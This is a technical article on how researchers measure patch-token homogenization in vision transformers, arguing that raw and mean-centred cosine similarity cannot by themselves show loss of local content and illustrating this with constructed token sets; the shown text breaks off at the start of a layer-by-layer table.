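# Measuring patch-token homogenization in vision transformers beyond raw cosine similarity

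## Patch tokens, homogenization and the difference between erasure and compression

A vision transformer is a neural network that treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. It represents each patch as a vector of numbers, called a patch token, and updates these tokens together, layer by layer. In many trained models, the patch tokens of one image become more alike with depth or as training goes on, which researchers call homogenization or oversmoothing. This growth in similarity does not by itself show that the tokens have lost their local content, though many researchers take it as a sign that they have. A token's local content is the information about its own patch (colour, texture, edges, object part) that other patches of the image do not share. Tokens can keep this information and still become more alike if the network adds a large component that is common to all of them.

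### From image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, which was designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each colour patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned matrix maps these values to a vector of fixed size (also 768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. Most models also add a CLS token to the sequence, which does not correspond to any patch. Its final state usually serves as a summary of the whole image.

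The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the Base model. Each block starts with attention. For each token, attention computes positive weights over all the tokens in the image. The weights add up to one, and attention uses them to take a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The block computes several such averages in parallel and combines them into one update. A small network called an MLP then processes each token separately, so information moves between patches only through attention.

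Some of the resulting similarity is useful. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained small vision transformers under varying limits on how much information attention could pass. With attention removed, the model reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary model. The top-scoring class also varied from patch to patch without attention, with an effective count often above fifty classes per image. Agreement between patches and accuracy both rose as Murphy loosened the limit.

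In each block, residual connections add the attention update to a token and then add the MLP update to the result, so neither update replaces the token. After twelve blocks, the token is the original patch embedding plus 24 updates. The embedding always remains a term in that sum, though a later update can cancel part of it, and large updates can leave it as a small fraction of the total.

### Why similar tokens are a worry

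If all 196 patch tokens become near-copies of one image summary, any task that has to tell patches apart suffers. Such tasks include segmentation, which assigns a class to every region of the image, and tracking, which follows an object through a video by matching patch tokens between frames. *DINOv3* (2025) reports this kind of decline in a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters trained without labels. The model's segmentation score fell after roughly 200,000 training iterations, while its classification accuracy kept improving. The cosine similarity between the CLS token and the patch tokens also rose during training, and the paper concludes that "the locality of the patch features diminishes".

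Interpreting high patch similarity as a loss of patch-specific information has become common since the first reports in 2021. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) equates a higher average cosine with tokens that are less specific to their patches. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) more carefully notes that a high cosine between neighbouring patches could mean either good local structure or collapse, and uses the patch tokens' cosine with the CLS token to distinguish the two. Both cosines rise with depth in a standard model, and the paper infers that patch tokens gradually lose distinct local information. But adding the same large vector to every token, including CLS, would also raise both cosines without removing local information.

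The fall in segmentation is better evidence, since it shows that a simple readout of the patch tokens got worse at a real task. But segmentation doesn't test local content alone. It also requires object categories, so performance can fall when a model gets worse at either. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, found that features from shallow layers can line up better with foreground regions than deep features do, yet perform worse on dense prediction tasks, which need an output for every location.

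*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) connects the long active lifetime of early-layer features with an older claim about the language model BERT, that residual connections carry such features to the end of the network with "gradually decayed weight". If high similarity between patch tokens meant that their content was lost, that claim would be doubtful for vision transformers.

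Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested whether information about each patch's distance from the camera persists across layers. Sanghavi fitted a linear decoder for distance at every layer of a classification model, swapped only the component along the decoder's direction between images, and measured how much the predictions of later decoders changed. Swaps in middle layers kept 76% of their effect one layer later, while the effect of swaps in early layers fell below 5% within two layers. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. Another possibility is that the old component stays in the running sum along a direction that later decoders no longer use.

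### Three definitions of oversmoothing

Researchers use the word "oversmoothing" for three different conditions. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, set them side by side, each as a limit at infinite depth:

- Input convergence: all tokens approach the same vector. Write the token matrix as the mean token repeated in every row, plus a remainder. The size of the remainder relative to the mean part goes to 0.
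- Angle convergence: the angle between any two tokens goes to 0, so the average cosine over pairs goes to 1.
- Rank collapse: the matrix approaches rank one, where every token is a multiple of a single vector. The measure is effective rank, a continuous count of the directions in use, and it goes to 1.

Input convergence implies angle convergence, which implies rank collapse, but neither converse holds. Tokens that point the same way but differ in length have zero angles between them and are not equal. If 98 tokens equal some nonzero vector v and the other 98 equal −v, the matrix has rank one, but about half of all token pairs point in opposite directions.

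The conditions also differ in how much local content they allow. Identical tokens carry none. If the angles between tokens are all zero, the tokens can still differ in length, so each patch keeps one positive number. If the token matrix has rank one, each patch keeps one number that can also be negative. A single number can carry some information about a patch's colour, texture and edges, but very little.

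Before the limit is reached, even the ordering no longer holds. Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, measure similarity as the share of the tokens' total squared length that belongs to their mean. They note that this share can be 0.99 while the matrix is still numerically full-rank. The tokens are then nearly converged by input and by angle, but the remaining 1% can spread over every available direction. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes another intermediate case in trained vision transformers, where some tokens reach a mutual cosine of 1 and the rest do not, so the rank drops but stays above one.

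The best-known theorem on the subject concerns a transformer without residual connections or MLPs, which nobody uses in practice. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, under a bound on the weights, the output of this network converges to a rank-one matrix with identical rows. They call the result rank collapse, though identical rows meet the strictest of the three definitions. The convergence is very fast because attention weights differ from one token to the next only when the tokens themselves differ. As the differences shrink, every token receives nearly the same weighted average, which makes the differences shrink faster. Residual connections provide a path through the network that skips every layer, and Dong and colleagues show that with them the differences do not shrink at all for infinitely many settings of the weights.

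The effect of an ordinary block is less settled. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) treats attention as a filter that preserves the mean token and suppresses the remainder. The paper calls the remainder "high-frequency", but it includes every difference between patches, even coarse ones. In this account, the residual connection stops the remainder from vanishing but cannot strengthen it relative to the mean, so its share inevitably declines. Dovonon and colleagues dispute that the decline is inevitable. If the learned matrices that transform the averaged tokens have eigenvalues between −1 and 0, a block in effect subtracts a smoothed copy of the tokens from the tokens, and the mean shrinks relative to the remainder. In their simplified model, this leads to rank collapse without angle convergence. The model repeats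 one attention matrix and one set of weights at every layer and omits the MLP and normalization, so measurements on trained networks are stronger evidence. Those measurements are mixed. Four ImageNet models moved towards oversmoothing with depth, although effective rank stayed fairly high in the twelve-layer ones. A small model trained on the CIFAR100 image set moved away from oversmoothing by all three measures.

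### Erasure and compression

All three definitions describe the geometry of a token matrix without referring to what the patches look like. Describing their content takes two more terms. Erasure means that local content can no longer be recovered from the token, and compression means that it can still be recovered but takes up a smaller share of the token's length or variance. Wang and colleagues write that attention alone "continuously erases" the remainder, while in a full block with residual connections it is "continuously diluted", which is compression.

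Suppose the local part of every token stays fixed while a common vector grows along some other direction until it makes up 99% of the squared length. The cosines between tokens approach 1. A linear decoder, which predicts a property of the patch as a weighted sum of the token's entries, does as well as before because it can give the new direction zero weight. If instead the local part shrinks tenfold, weights ten times as large compensate. But if compression makes the local part as small as the rounding error or other noise in the token, no weights can recover it.

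A claim that information can be "recovered" must also specify the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which holds full information about the sender's plans in Shannon's sense but tells nothing to a reader who cannot break the code. The paper defines usable information as the drop in prediction error (expected negative log-likelihood) when a decoder from a permitted family gets to see the data. If every decoder is permitted, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If only linear decoders with Gaussian errors of fixed variance are permitted, it reduces to R², the fraction of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance of the target. Computation on the data, such as decryption, can increase usable information but never Shannon information.

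A property is erased if no decoder can recover it, but a property that a linear decoder cannot recover may still be recoverable by a nonlinear one. Sanghavi's results for object boundaries show how easily these two cases can be confused. A linear decoder predicted from a single token whether a contour crossed its patch. Its average precision (maximum 1) was 0.456 on the initial embeddings, 0.833 at layer 5 and 0.617 at layer 12, against about 0.60 for most layers of a network with random weights. The layer 12 score shows that training added little boundary information that a linear decoder can recover there, but it does not show whether the final tokens hold such information in another form. The early rise also needs careful interpretation, because attention brings in information from neighbouring patches, which helps to identify a contour.

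Whether information can be decoded from a representation is a separate question from whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a representation can hold "leftover" information that no later computation touches. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer fine-tuned to count shapes. In the final layers, a linear decoder read the count from the tokens of object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those tokens between images left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the decoder did poorly, but the same swap could change the answer from 1 to 2. The final-layer result makes sense because a classifier that reads the CLS token has almost no attention steps left through which a patch token could reach it. Segmentation with a new readout trained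 on frozen tokens depends on whether the information is recoverable, and the model's own use of it matters only for claims about how the model reaches its answer.

### The test token sets

We rarely know what a trained model's tokens still contain, but we do know what five constructed token sets contain. Each set has 196 tokens, the same number as for one 224-pixel image.

The tokens in BASE have zero mean and vary only along fifty orthogonal directions, with variance 1 along each. Their average squared length is therefore 50, and for simplicity every token has exactly that squared length. The value along each direction is a property of the patch, so all of the variance is local content. The directions are the same for every image, so a decoder fitted on some images can be tested on others.

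SHARED is BASE with the same vector m added to every token, at right angles to the fifty directions. We give m a squared length of about 117 so that it accounts for 70% of the tokens' squared length. This vector is the shared mean component, the average that every token of the image contains. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports something similar in trained models, where raw similarity has a high baseline that goes away once the image's mean token is subtracted.

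DOMINANT is BASE plus one extra direction d, also orthogonal to the fifty. Half the patches have the value +a along d and the other half have −a, in a pattern uncorrelated with the local content. The variance along d equals that of the fifty directions combined, so a² = 50 and a is about 7.1. A direction that accounts for this much of the variance between tokens is called a dominant direction. It adds nothing to the mean because the positive and negative values cancel.

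NOISE has the same geometry as BASE (zero mean, fifty equal variances and tokens of equal length), but random values unrelated to the patches replace the local content. STRIPPED is DOMINANT without the local content, which leaves only +a or −a along d.

| Set | Token of patch i | Local content | Local share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | lᵢ | kept | 100% |
| SHARED | lᵢ + m | kept | 30% |
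| DOMINANT | lᵢ ± a·d | kept | 50% |
| NOISE | random rᵢ | absent | 0% |
| STRIPPED | ± a·d | absent | 0% |

BASE, SHARED and DOMINANT contain the same local vectors lᵢ, and a linear decoder can recover them in full from any of the three. Relative to BASE, SHARED and DOMINANT show compression, while NOISE and STRIPPED show erasure. In real tokens, by contrast, local content has unequal variances and often correlates with the dominant directions, and a network can erase texture while keeping colour.

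## What the average cosine between patch tokens computes

The cosine of the angle between two tokens is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the tokens point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Raw cosine similarity averages this number over all pairs of different patches in an image, and then over images.

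Gong, Wang and colleagues made one of the first such measurements in vision transformers in *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification* (2021). They took the absolute value of each cosine before averaging, left out the CLS token and used 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set. In a 24-layer DeiT-Base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the average grew with depth and exceeded 0.7 after the last layer. It also grew in Swin-Base, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. The average did not obviously rise in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, where they treated each position of the feature map as a patch.

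Gong and colleagues concluded that attention turns different patches into similar vectors, "yielding information loss and performance degradation". They thought this might partly explain why extra depth did not help DeiT-Base, which reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet with both 12 and 24 layers.

### Training against similarity

To test the idea, Gong and colleagues added three losses to the training of these models. The cosine loss is the average absolute cosine between final tokens, so it directly penalizes high similarity. The contrastive loss is lower when a patch's final token matches that patch's first-layer token better than the average of the other final tokens does. The mixing loss applies to inputs that combine patches from two images, and it trains each token to predict the class of the image its patch came from. With all three losses, the accuracy of the 24-layer DeiT-Base rose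 from 82.1% to 83.3%, and its final cosine fell to about the level of ResNet-50.

Accuracy did improve, but the cosine loss contributed little to the gain. Used alone, the cosine loss gave 82.5%, the contrastive loss 82.6%, and the mixing loss 82.8%. The contrastive and mixing losses together gave 83.3%, and adding the cosine loss did not change the accuracy. The contrastive and mixing losses do more than spread the tokens out. The contrastive loss rewards the network for carrying early patch content through to the final layer, and the mixing loss supplies a class label for every patch.

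Gong and colleagues also changed the training recipe, dropping two standard forms of data augmentation that do not work with the mixing loss. They describe their losses as a natural protection against overfitting, and their results support that. Without random erasing, another augmentation, the ordinary 12-layer model reached 77.5% and the model with the three losses reached 82.7%. Better regularization could therefore account for much of the improvement, whether or not the ordinary model's tokens had lost anything.

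ImageNet accuracy is a poor test of local content because it scores one answer for the whole image. Segmentation results test local content more directly. On the ADE20K benchmark, the losses raised Swin-Base from 48.1 to 48.4 mIoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) and Swin-Large from 52.0 to 53.1. But Gong and colleagues fine-tuned these networks for segmentation, so the scores reflect what the networks could learn rather than what their tokens contained before. To show that the ordinary model had lost information, one would have to try to recover it from that model's tokens.

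### An identity for the average

Some algebra shows what the average cosine can reveal. Divide each of the n tokens by its length to get unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ, and let ū be their mean. The squared length of their sum is n²|ū|². Written out, it is also the sum of n² dot products. Of these, n pair a token with itself and equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) are the cosines between different patches. If S is the average of those cosines, then

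n²|ū|² = n + n(n − 1)S, and so S = (n|ū|² − 1) / (n − 1).

With 196 patches, S and |ū|² differ by at most about 0.005, so the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean unit token. When all tokens have the same length, this is the share of their squared length that belongs to the shared mean component, which is the quantity Yu and Zhang measure.

Each unit token is the sum of the mean ū and a remainder, and the average squared length of the remainders is 1 − |ū|². The average cosine therefore determines how large the remainders are on average, but not how they are arranged. They may all lie along one line or spread over hundreds of directions, and they may carry accurate information about the patches or be random.

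If tokens of equal length have zero mean, then ū is zero and S is exactly −1/(n − 1) for any arrangement. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves this. An earlier report by the same research project had taken an average cosine near this value as evidence that training had produced a highly symmetrical arrangement of vectors. The new paper rejects that evidence because subtracting the mean guarantees the value.

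*Centering before Pruning* (Wen, Lee and Choi, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for a single token. The average cosine of token i with all the others is (n uᵢ·ū − 1)/(n − 1), and averaging this over all tokens gives the identity above. The single-token average shows how far that token departs from the pattern common to the image, and the paper uses it to help decide which tokens to keep when a model has to discard most of them. The paper also measures the visual tokens that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, feeds to its language model. Over 1,000 images the mean cosine was 0.37, so about 37% of the squared length of the normalized tokens came from their mean.

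A large mean can come from very few coordinates. If tokens have 768 entries, of which 767 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1 and the last is 42 in every token, the average cosine is about 42²/(42² + 767), or 0.70, all of it due to the last coordinate. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses a lemma of this kind to explain why certain outlier tokens in vision encoders resemble each other even across different images: they have very large values in the same few coordinates.

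### High scores with all the content, low scores with none

Adding the same vector c to every token does not change what a linear decoder with a bias term can predict, however long c is and even if it is not orthogonal to the local content. Suppose the decoder's prediction from a token x is w·x + b, with weights w and bias b. After c is added, a decoder with the same weights and the bias b − w·c makes the same predictions, since w·(x + c) + b − w·c = w·x + b.

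The average cosine does change. If we add a vector of squared length s to BASE, at right angles to the local content, the average cosine becomes about s/(s + 50). At s = 117, which gives SHARED, it is 0.70. It rises to 0.90 at s = 450 and 0.99 at s = 4,950.

This argument holds only if c is the same for all images. If each image adds its own vector, w·c changes from image to image and a single bias cannot cancel it. A decoder whose weights are orthogonal to all of these vectors is still unaffected. Otherwise, its predictions have an error that is the same for every patch of an image, so comparisons between patches of that image remain correct.

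The score also fails in the other direction. NOISE contains no local content, yet it has the same score as BASE, −0.005. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to each other, so a network that replaced its tokens with noise would appear highly diverse by this measure.

The score can improve while local content becomes a smaller share of each token. For example, we can add a position vector to each token of SHARED, using a different vector for each of the 196 positions in the 14 by 14 grid. Each vector has squared length 1,000 and is orthogonal to the other position vectors and to the original tokens, which is easily possible in 768 dimensions. The average cosine then falls from 0.70 to 0.10, and the local share of the squared length falls from 30% to about 4%. A network trained with a cosine loss could therefore lower its penalty by labelling each token with its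 position, without learning anything more about the patch.

Pooling also affects the score. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models the hidden states of transformers as a shared vector plus independent noise. Averaging k tokens leaves the shared vector unchanged but divides the squared length of the noise by k, so averages over more tokens are more similar to each other. If we replaced the tokens of SHARED with averages over groups of four, the score would rise from 0.70 to about 0.90. The effect is weaker in real images because neighbouring patches have related content. Still, a network such as Swin, which merges neighbouring patches between its stages, may score higher partly because its tokens cover larger areas.

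### Signed and absolute averages

The identity applies to signed cosines, whereas Gong and colleagues averaged absolute values. The two averages are equal when all cosines are positive. In the LLaVA tokens that Wen and colleagues measured, the averages differ by at most 0.023, because 2.3% of pairs had a negative cosine and none fell below −0.5.

The signed and absolute averages differ most when the tokens split into two groups pointing in opposite directions. In STRIPPED, each token has a cosine of 1 with 97 others and −1 with 98. These nearly cancel, so the signed average is −0.005 even though the matrix has rank one. The absolute average is 1.

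This is because the absolute average depends on the spread of the cosines as well as their mean. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) proves that for zero-mean tokens of similar length, the variance of the cosine is close to one divided by an effective dimension. This dimension is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. It differs from effective rank, which uses entropy. BASE has an effective dimension of 50, so its cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.14 and an average absolute value of about 0.11. In DOMINANT, the one strong direction lowers the effective dimension to 100²/(50 + 50²), or 3.9, and the cosines cluster around +0.5 and −0.5.

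| Set | Local content | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | kept | −0.005 | 0.11 |
| SHARED | kept | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| DOMINANT | kept | −0.005 | 0.50 |
| NOISE | absent | −0.005 | 0.11 |
| STRIPPED | absent | −0.005 | 1.00 |

Only SHARED has a high signed average, and it has lost no content. The absolute average is high for STRIPPED, but it is also far higher for SHARED and DOMINANT, which retain all their content, than for NOISE.

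An absolute average above 0.7, like the one in the 24-layer DeiT-Base, could therefore come from a shared mean component, a dominant direction, or both. A shared mean seems more likely to be the main cause, given the high signed baseline that *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* reports. In training, a penalty on the signed average reaches its minimum once the mean unit token is zero, while a penalty on the absolute average still discourages dominant directions.

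### The dispute over anisotropy in language models

Language model researchers have debated the same measure under the name anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to favour some directions over others. In 2019, Ethayarajh reported that the average cosine between the vectors of random words was close to 1 in some models. Others adopted the description of vectors lying in a "narrow cone" that leaves most of the space unused, and several proposed ways to widen the cone.

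Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, objected that the average cosine does not measure anisotropy. Mathematically, a distribution is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, regardless of its mean. The average cosine depends heavily on the mean, which can be very large. In GPT-2, entries of the mean vector ranged from about −32 to 198. Once the mean is zero, the average cosine goes to 0 whatever the shape of the data. Rudman and colleagues illustrate this with three two-dimensional clouds of points in which one axis has 1, 3 and 75 times the variance of the other. All three are perfectly isotropic according to the average cosine. It has only one of the six properties they require of a good measure, which is that rotating the data leaves it unchanged.

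Their replacement, IsoScore, measures how far the variances along the principal directions are from being equal, then converts the result into a number of dimensions in use. That number simplifies to the effective dimension defined above, so IsoScore captures the spread of the cosines between centred tokens, whereas the average cosine captures the shared mean. The number is 50 for BASE, SHARED and NOISE, 3.9 for DOMINANT and 1 for STRIPPED. Adding a shared vector does not change it, but it still cannot distinguish content from noise. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out a related limit of a later version of the score, which gives the amount of anisotropy but not the directions responsible.

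IsoScore is also hard to use on a single image. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, show that the score is too low when there are fewer points than dimensions, and one image has only 196 tokens in 768 dimensions. Their later version of the score compensates by blending in variances estimated from a much larger sample.

An experiment in the same paper is a useful comparison for the diversity losses used in vision transformers. Rudman and Eickhoff trained language models with an earlier method that penalizes the average signed cosine. The penalty moved the mean of the vectors but did not change how evenly their variance was spread, as one would expect from the identity. They then used their own score to raise or lower isotropy directly. Lowering it tended to improve performance across three language models and nine tasks, so a more even spread is evidently not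 always better, at least in language.

The other side of the dispute holds that anisotropy is a real property of transformers and that its causes deserve study. The usual explanation had been that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in one direction, and the other vectors follow. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports high average cosines in character-based models and in models of speech and images, where rare words cannot be the explanation. Some vision transformers were exceptions, including one ViT with a low average in every layer. Most of the convolutional networks tested also had low averages.

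Godey and colleagues drew their pairs from the whole dataset, so most pairs came from different images. Their score reflects what all images have in common, whereas homogenization concerns the patches of one image. The average cosine can be low across the dataset and high within each image if the mean patch token differs between images.

Godey and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by adding a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer block. The outputs were always slightly more similar to one another than the inputs were. As the common vector grew, attention became sharper, concentrating its weight on fewer tokens. In a BERT model followed through training, the queries and keys (the vectors whose dot products determine the attention weights) drifted along a common line while attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that the shared component may help a model attend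 selectively. If that holds for vision transformers, a rising cosine could accompany better use of differences between patches. They could not test this in vision transformers because they lacked published checkpoints from the middle of training.

One of their tests is harder to interpret. They checked whether layers with a longer mean vector also have a higher average cosine, and found a significant correlation for vision transformers but not for most convolutional networks. They took the missing correlation as a sign of something other than a shared drift. But by the identity, a high signed average always requires a large mean of the unit tokens. The length of the ordinary mean vector also depends on the tokens' lengths, which change from layer to layer, so the correlation can vanish even when a shared component accounts for the whole score.

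*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) replied directly to the word "inherent" in the earlier paper's title. It identified the large Pythia language models as transformers without anisotropy, so attention evidently does not make anisotropy unavoidable. But neither side tested whether a large shared component destroys the information in individual vectors, so a reader can accept that anisotropy is real and still reject the inference from high cosine to lost content.

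*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the average cosine, layer by layer, with the distance between nearest neighbours and with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many coordinates are needed to describe the data. In language models and convolutional networks, the cosine changed across layers very differently from both other measures. In vision transformers, the cosine changed drastically at the last layer.

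### Before and after layer normalization

The average cosine depends on where in a transformer block a researcher measures the tokens, mainly because of layer normalization. In most vision transformers, each block applies layer normalization to a copy of the tokens before attention and again before the MLP, while the running sum stays unnormalized. One more normalization follows the last block.

Layer normalization treats each token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's entries from every entry and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gains and biases are the same for all tokens.

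The first two steps have a limited effect on cosines. Division changes only the token's length, which doesn't affect the cosine, and subtraction removes only the direction in which all entries are equal. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* measures patch similarity after these two steps, without the gains and biases, so its similarities should be close to those of the unnormalized tokens unless the tokens have a large component in that direction.

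The learned gain and bias in layer normalization can move the average cosine almost anywhere. In the earlier example, where one coordinate equals 42 in every token, a gain of 1/42 on that coordinate lowers the average cosine from 0.70 to nearly 0. A large bias can raise it again, because it adds the same vector to every token. A linear decoder can undo both steps by rescaling its weights, as long as no gain is zero, and adjusting its own bias term. Layer normalization discards only the average entry and the scale of each token.

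Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured cosines before and after the normalization that precedes attention. They tested three variants of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and the supervised DeiT-III. After normalization, the cosine between the CLS token and the patch tokens dropped sharply in all four models, to around zero in two of the DINOv2 variants and below zero in standard DINOv2 and DeiT-III. The cosine between patch tokens fell only slightly and stayed positive.

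Marouani and colleagues trace the difference to particular coordinates. Some have large values only in patch tokens and others only in the CLS token, so the learned gains and biases can change one kind of token and leave the other mostly unchanged. A coordinate that is large in all the patch tokens makes them more similar to each other but not to CLS. In the same model, CLS and patch tokens can therefore match closely in the running sum but not at all at the input to attention. Marouani and colleagues interpret the slight fall in similarity between patches as a regularizing effect that probably helps prevent rank collapse. But a somewhat smaller shared mean would lower the cosine in the same way without changing the rank, so the cosine can't confirm this interpretation.

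Attention changes the average cosine in two opposing steps. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, use the average cosine to measure oversmoothing and model each normalized token as a shared mean plus a remainder. In the language model LLaMA3-8B, they separated attention's linear transformation of the tokens from its weighted averaging. Adding the transformed tokens to the residual stream without averaging lowered the cosine, and the averaging then raised it to slightly above its starting value. When they replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, the cosine rose much further. LLaMA3-8B lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the size of these effects may differ in vision transformers.

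The normalization after the final block matters most to anyone who uses a finished model. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) grouped patch tokens into 27 clusters by cosine similarity, before and after this step, and scored the clusters against the true regions of the images. Normalization raised the score by 15.3 mIoU points for the Base version of DINOv3 and 15.8 for the Large version. Most other models' scores changed by less than 5 points, and some fell. DINOv2 lost about 1 point in both sizes, and MoCov3 lost 6.4.

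Layer normalization works on one token at a time, so it cannot add information about a patch that the token did not already contain. The 15-point increase in DINOv3 must therefore come from making existing information usable by a cosine-based method. A few very large coordinates that the normalization's gains scale down would produce such an increase, but the paper does not establish the cause. The paper also used cosines to match points between pairs of images, where the same normalization changed DINOv3's score by only −2.9 points in the Base version and +2.2 in the Large version.

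## Subtracting the mean: what centred similarity shows and what it cannot show

The average cosine between patch tokens mostly reflects their shared mean. One remedy is to subtract a mean vector from every token and average the cosines again, which gives the mean-centred similarity. Researchers have used it both to correct the raw cosine and as a measure in its own right. Its interpretation depends first on which mean they subtract.

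### Three means and what each removes

A researcher can take the mean over the tokens of one image, over the tokens of a whole dataset, or over the tokens at one grid position in many images. To compare the three, write the token of image i at position p as

xᵢₚ = g + aᵢ + bₚ + rᵢₚ.

Here g is the mean of all tokens in the dataset, aᵢ is the mean token of image i minus g, and bₚ is the mean token at position p minus g. The last term, rᵢₚ, is the remainder.

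| Mean subtracted | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | g | aᵢ + bₚ + rᵢₚ |
| Position mean | g + bₚ | aᵢ + rᵢₚ |
| Image mean | g + aᵢ | bₚ + rᵢₚ |

Subtracting the dataset mean shifts every token by the same vector, which doesn't reduce what a linear decoder can recover. The average cosine within an image then depends on how much of the remaining length belongs to aᵢ. If the raw average is high and the centred average is low, the shared component is nearly the same vector in every image. If both are high, each image has its own component. For example, SHARED drops from 0.70 to about zero if all images contain the same m, but stays at 0.70 if each image has a different m and these vectors cancel across the dataset.

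The position mean matters most in early layers. For ImageNet models with 16-pixel patches, Krishna Kumar's *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* reports patch embeddings of length 7.9 and learned position vectors of length 9.5 in ViT-B. The corresponding lengths in the larger ViT-L are 11.9 and 20.1. If the two kinds of vector are roughly at right angles, position accounts for about 59% of the squared length entering the first block of ViT-B and 74% in ViT-L. Subtracting the image mean removes almost none of this position component, so image-centred cosines in the first layers largely compare positions.

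Subtracting the position mean also removes whatever photographs usually show at a given place, such as sky at the top. The method requires a fixed grid of tokens, which Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, does not have because it processes each image at its own resolution. In the sample Wen and colleagues measured, the number of tokens per image ranged from 88 to 529.

Subtracting the image mean is the usual choice in work on homogenization, and the only one of the three that removes information specific to the image. In a photograph of a clear sky, every token encodes the colour blue, so the mean does too. Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences between patches. This suits a narrow definition of local content, but a decoder that has to predict a patch's colour may do worse, and a fixed bias cannot restore the lost information because the mean varies between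 images.

### The image mean carries information

In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) measured how much of the variance between tokens lies in the image means. They split the total variance in the last layer of image classifiers into three parts: differences between class means, differences between the image means within a class, and differences between the tokens of one image. Subtracting the image mean removes the first two parts.

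They also modified some attention heads, replacing the weighted average of transformed tokens with the difference between each token's own transformed vector and that average. As they converted more heads, the share of total variance within images fell sharply and the share between classes rose. The raw cosine in deep layers rose as well. These models classified better, although by the usual reading they had lost information. ImageNet accuracy was 81.45% with no converted heads, 82.73% with three of the twelve heads in each layer converted, and 82.32% with all twelve.

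For classification, then, a larger share of variance in the image mean can be an improvement. Results are more mixed for segmentation, which needs differences between patches. Zhang and Papyan trained smaller models without labels and fitted a linear readout to the models' frozen tokens. The readout scored 30.27 mIoU for the ordinary model, 32.11 with three of six heads converted and 30.04 with all six converted. The difference between the ordinary model and the one with all six heads converted is within the variation between training runs.

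*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a mean token describes its image. It averages the centred patch activations of each image and compares the result with vectors for "apple" and "orange" derived from text. (The mean used for centring must cover more than one image, or this average would be zero.) In InternVL 3 8B, a model that takes both images and text, the average was closer to the matching word than to the other in every layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the average did not separate the two in some middle layers, but the best-matching single patch did.

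Wen and colleagues' pruning experiments show a second drawback of centring. They used a method that repeatedly keeps the token least similar to those it has already kept. With 32 of 576 tokens left, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 90.4% of its full performance on four benchmarks when the method used raw cosines and 88.2% when it used image-centred ones. The model received the original tokens in both cases, so the loss came from a worse choice of which tokens to keep.

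Wen and colleagues explain this by noting that the cosine ignores a token's length, which after centring is its distance from the image mean. A token that barely differs from the mean can look distinctive because its small difference points in an unusual direction. When they combined centred cosines with a preference for tokens that stand out in the raw space, performance rose to 92.6%. Ignoring length is a serious omission when measuring homogenization, because the distance from the mean shrinks as tokens converge.

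### Raw and centred similarity by layer

Krishna Kumar computed the raw and image-centred averages after every block of three models, using the ImageNet validation set. ViT-S and ViT-B have twelve blocks, numbered from 0 to 11, and ViT-L has twenty-four. Each cell below gives the raw average, then the centred one.

| Stage | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
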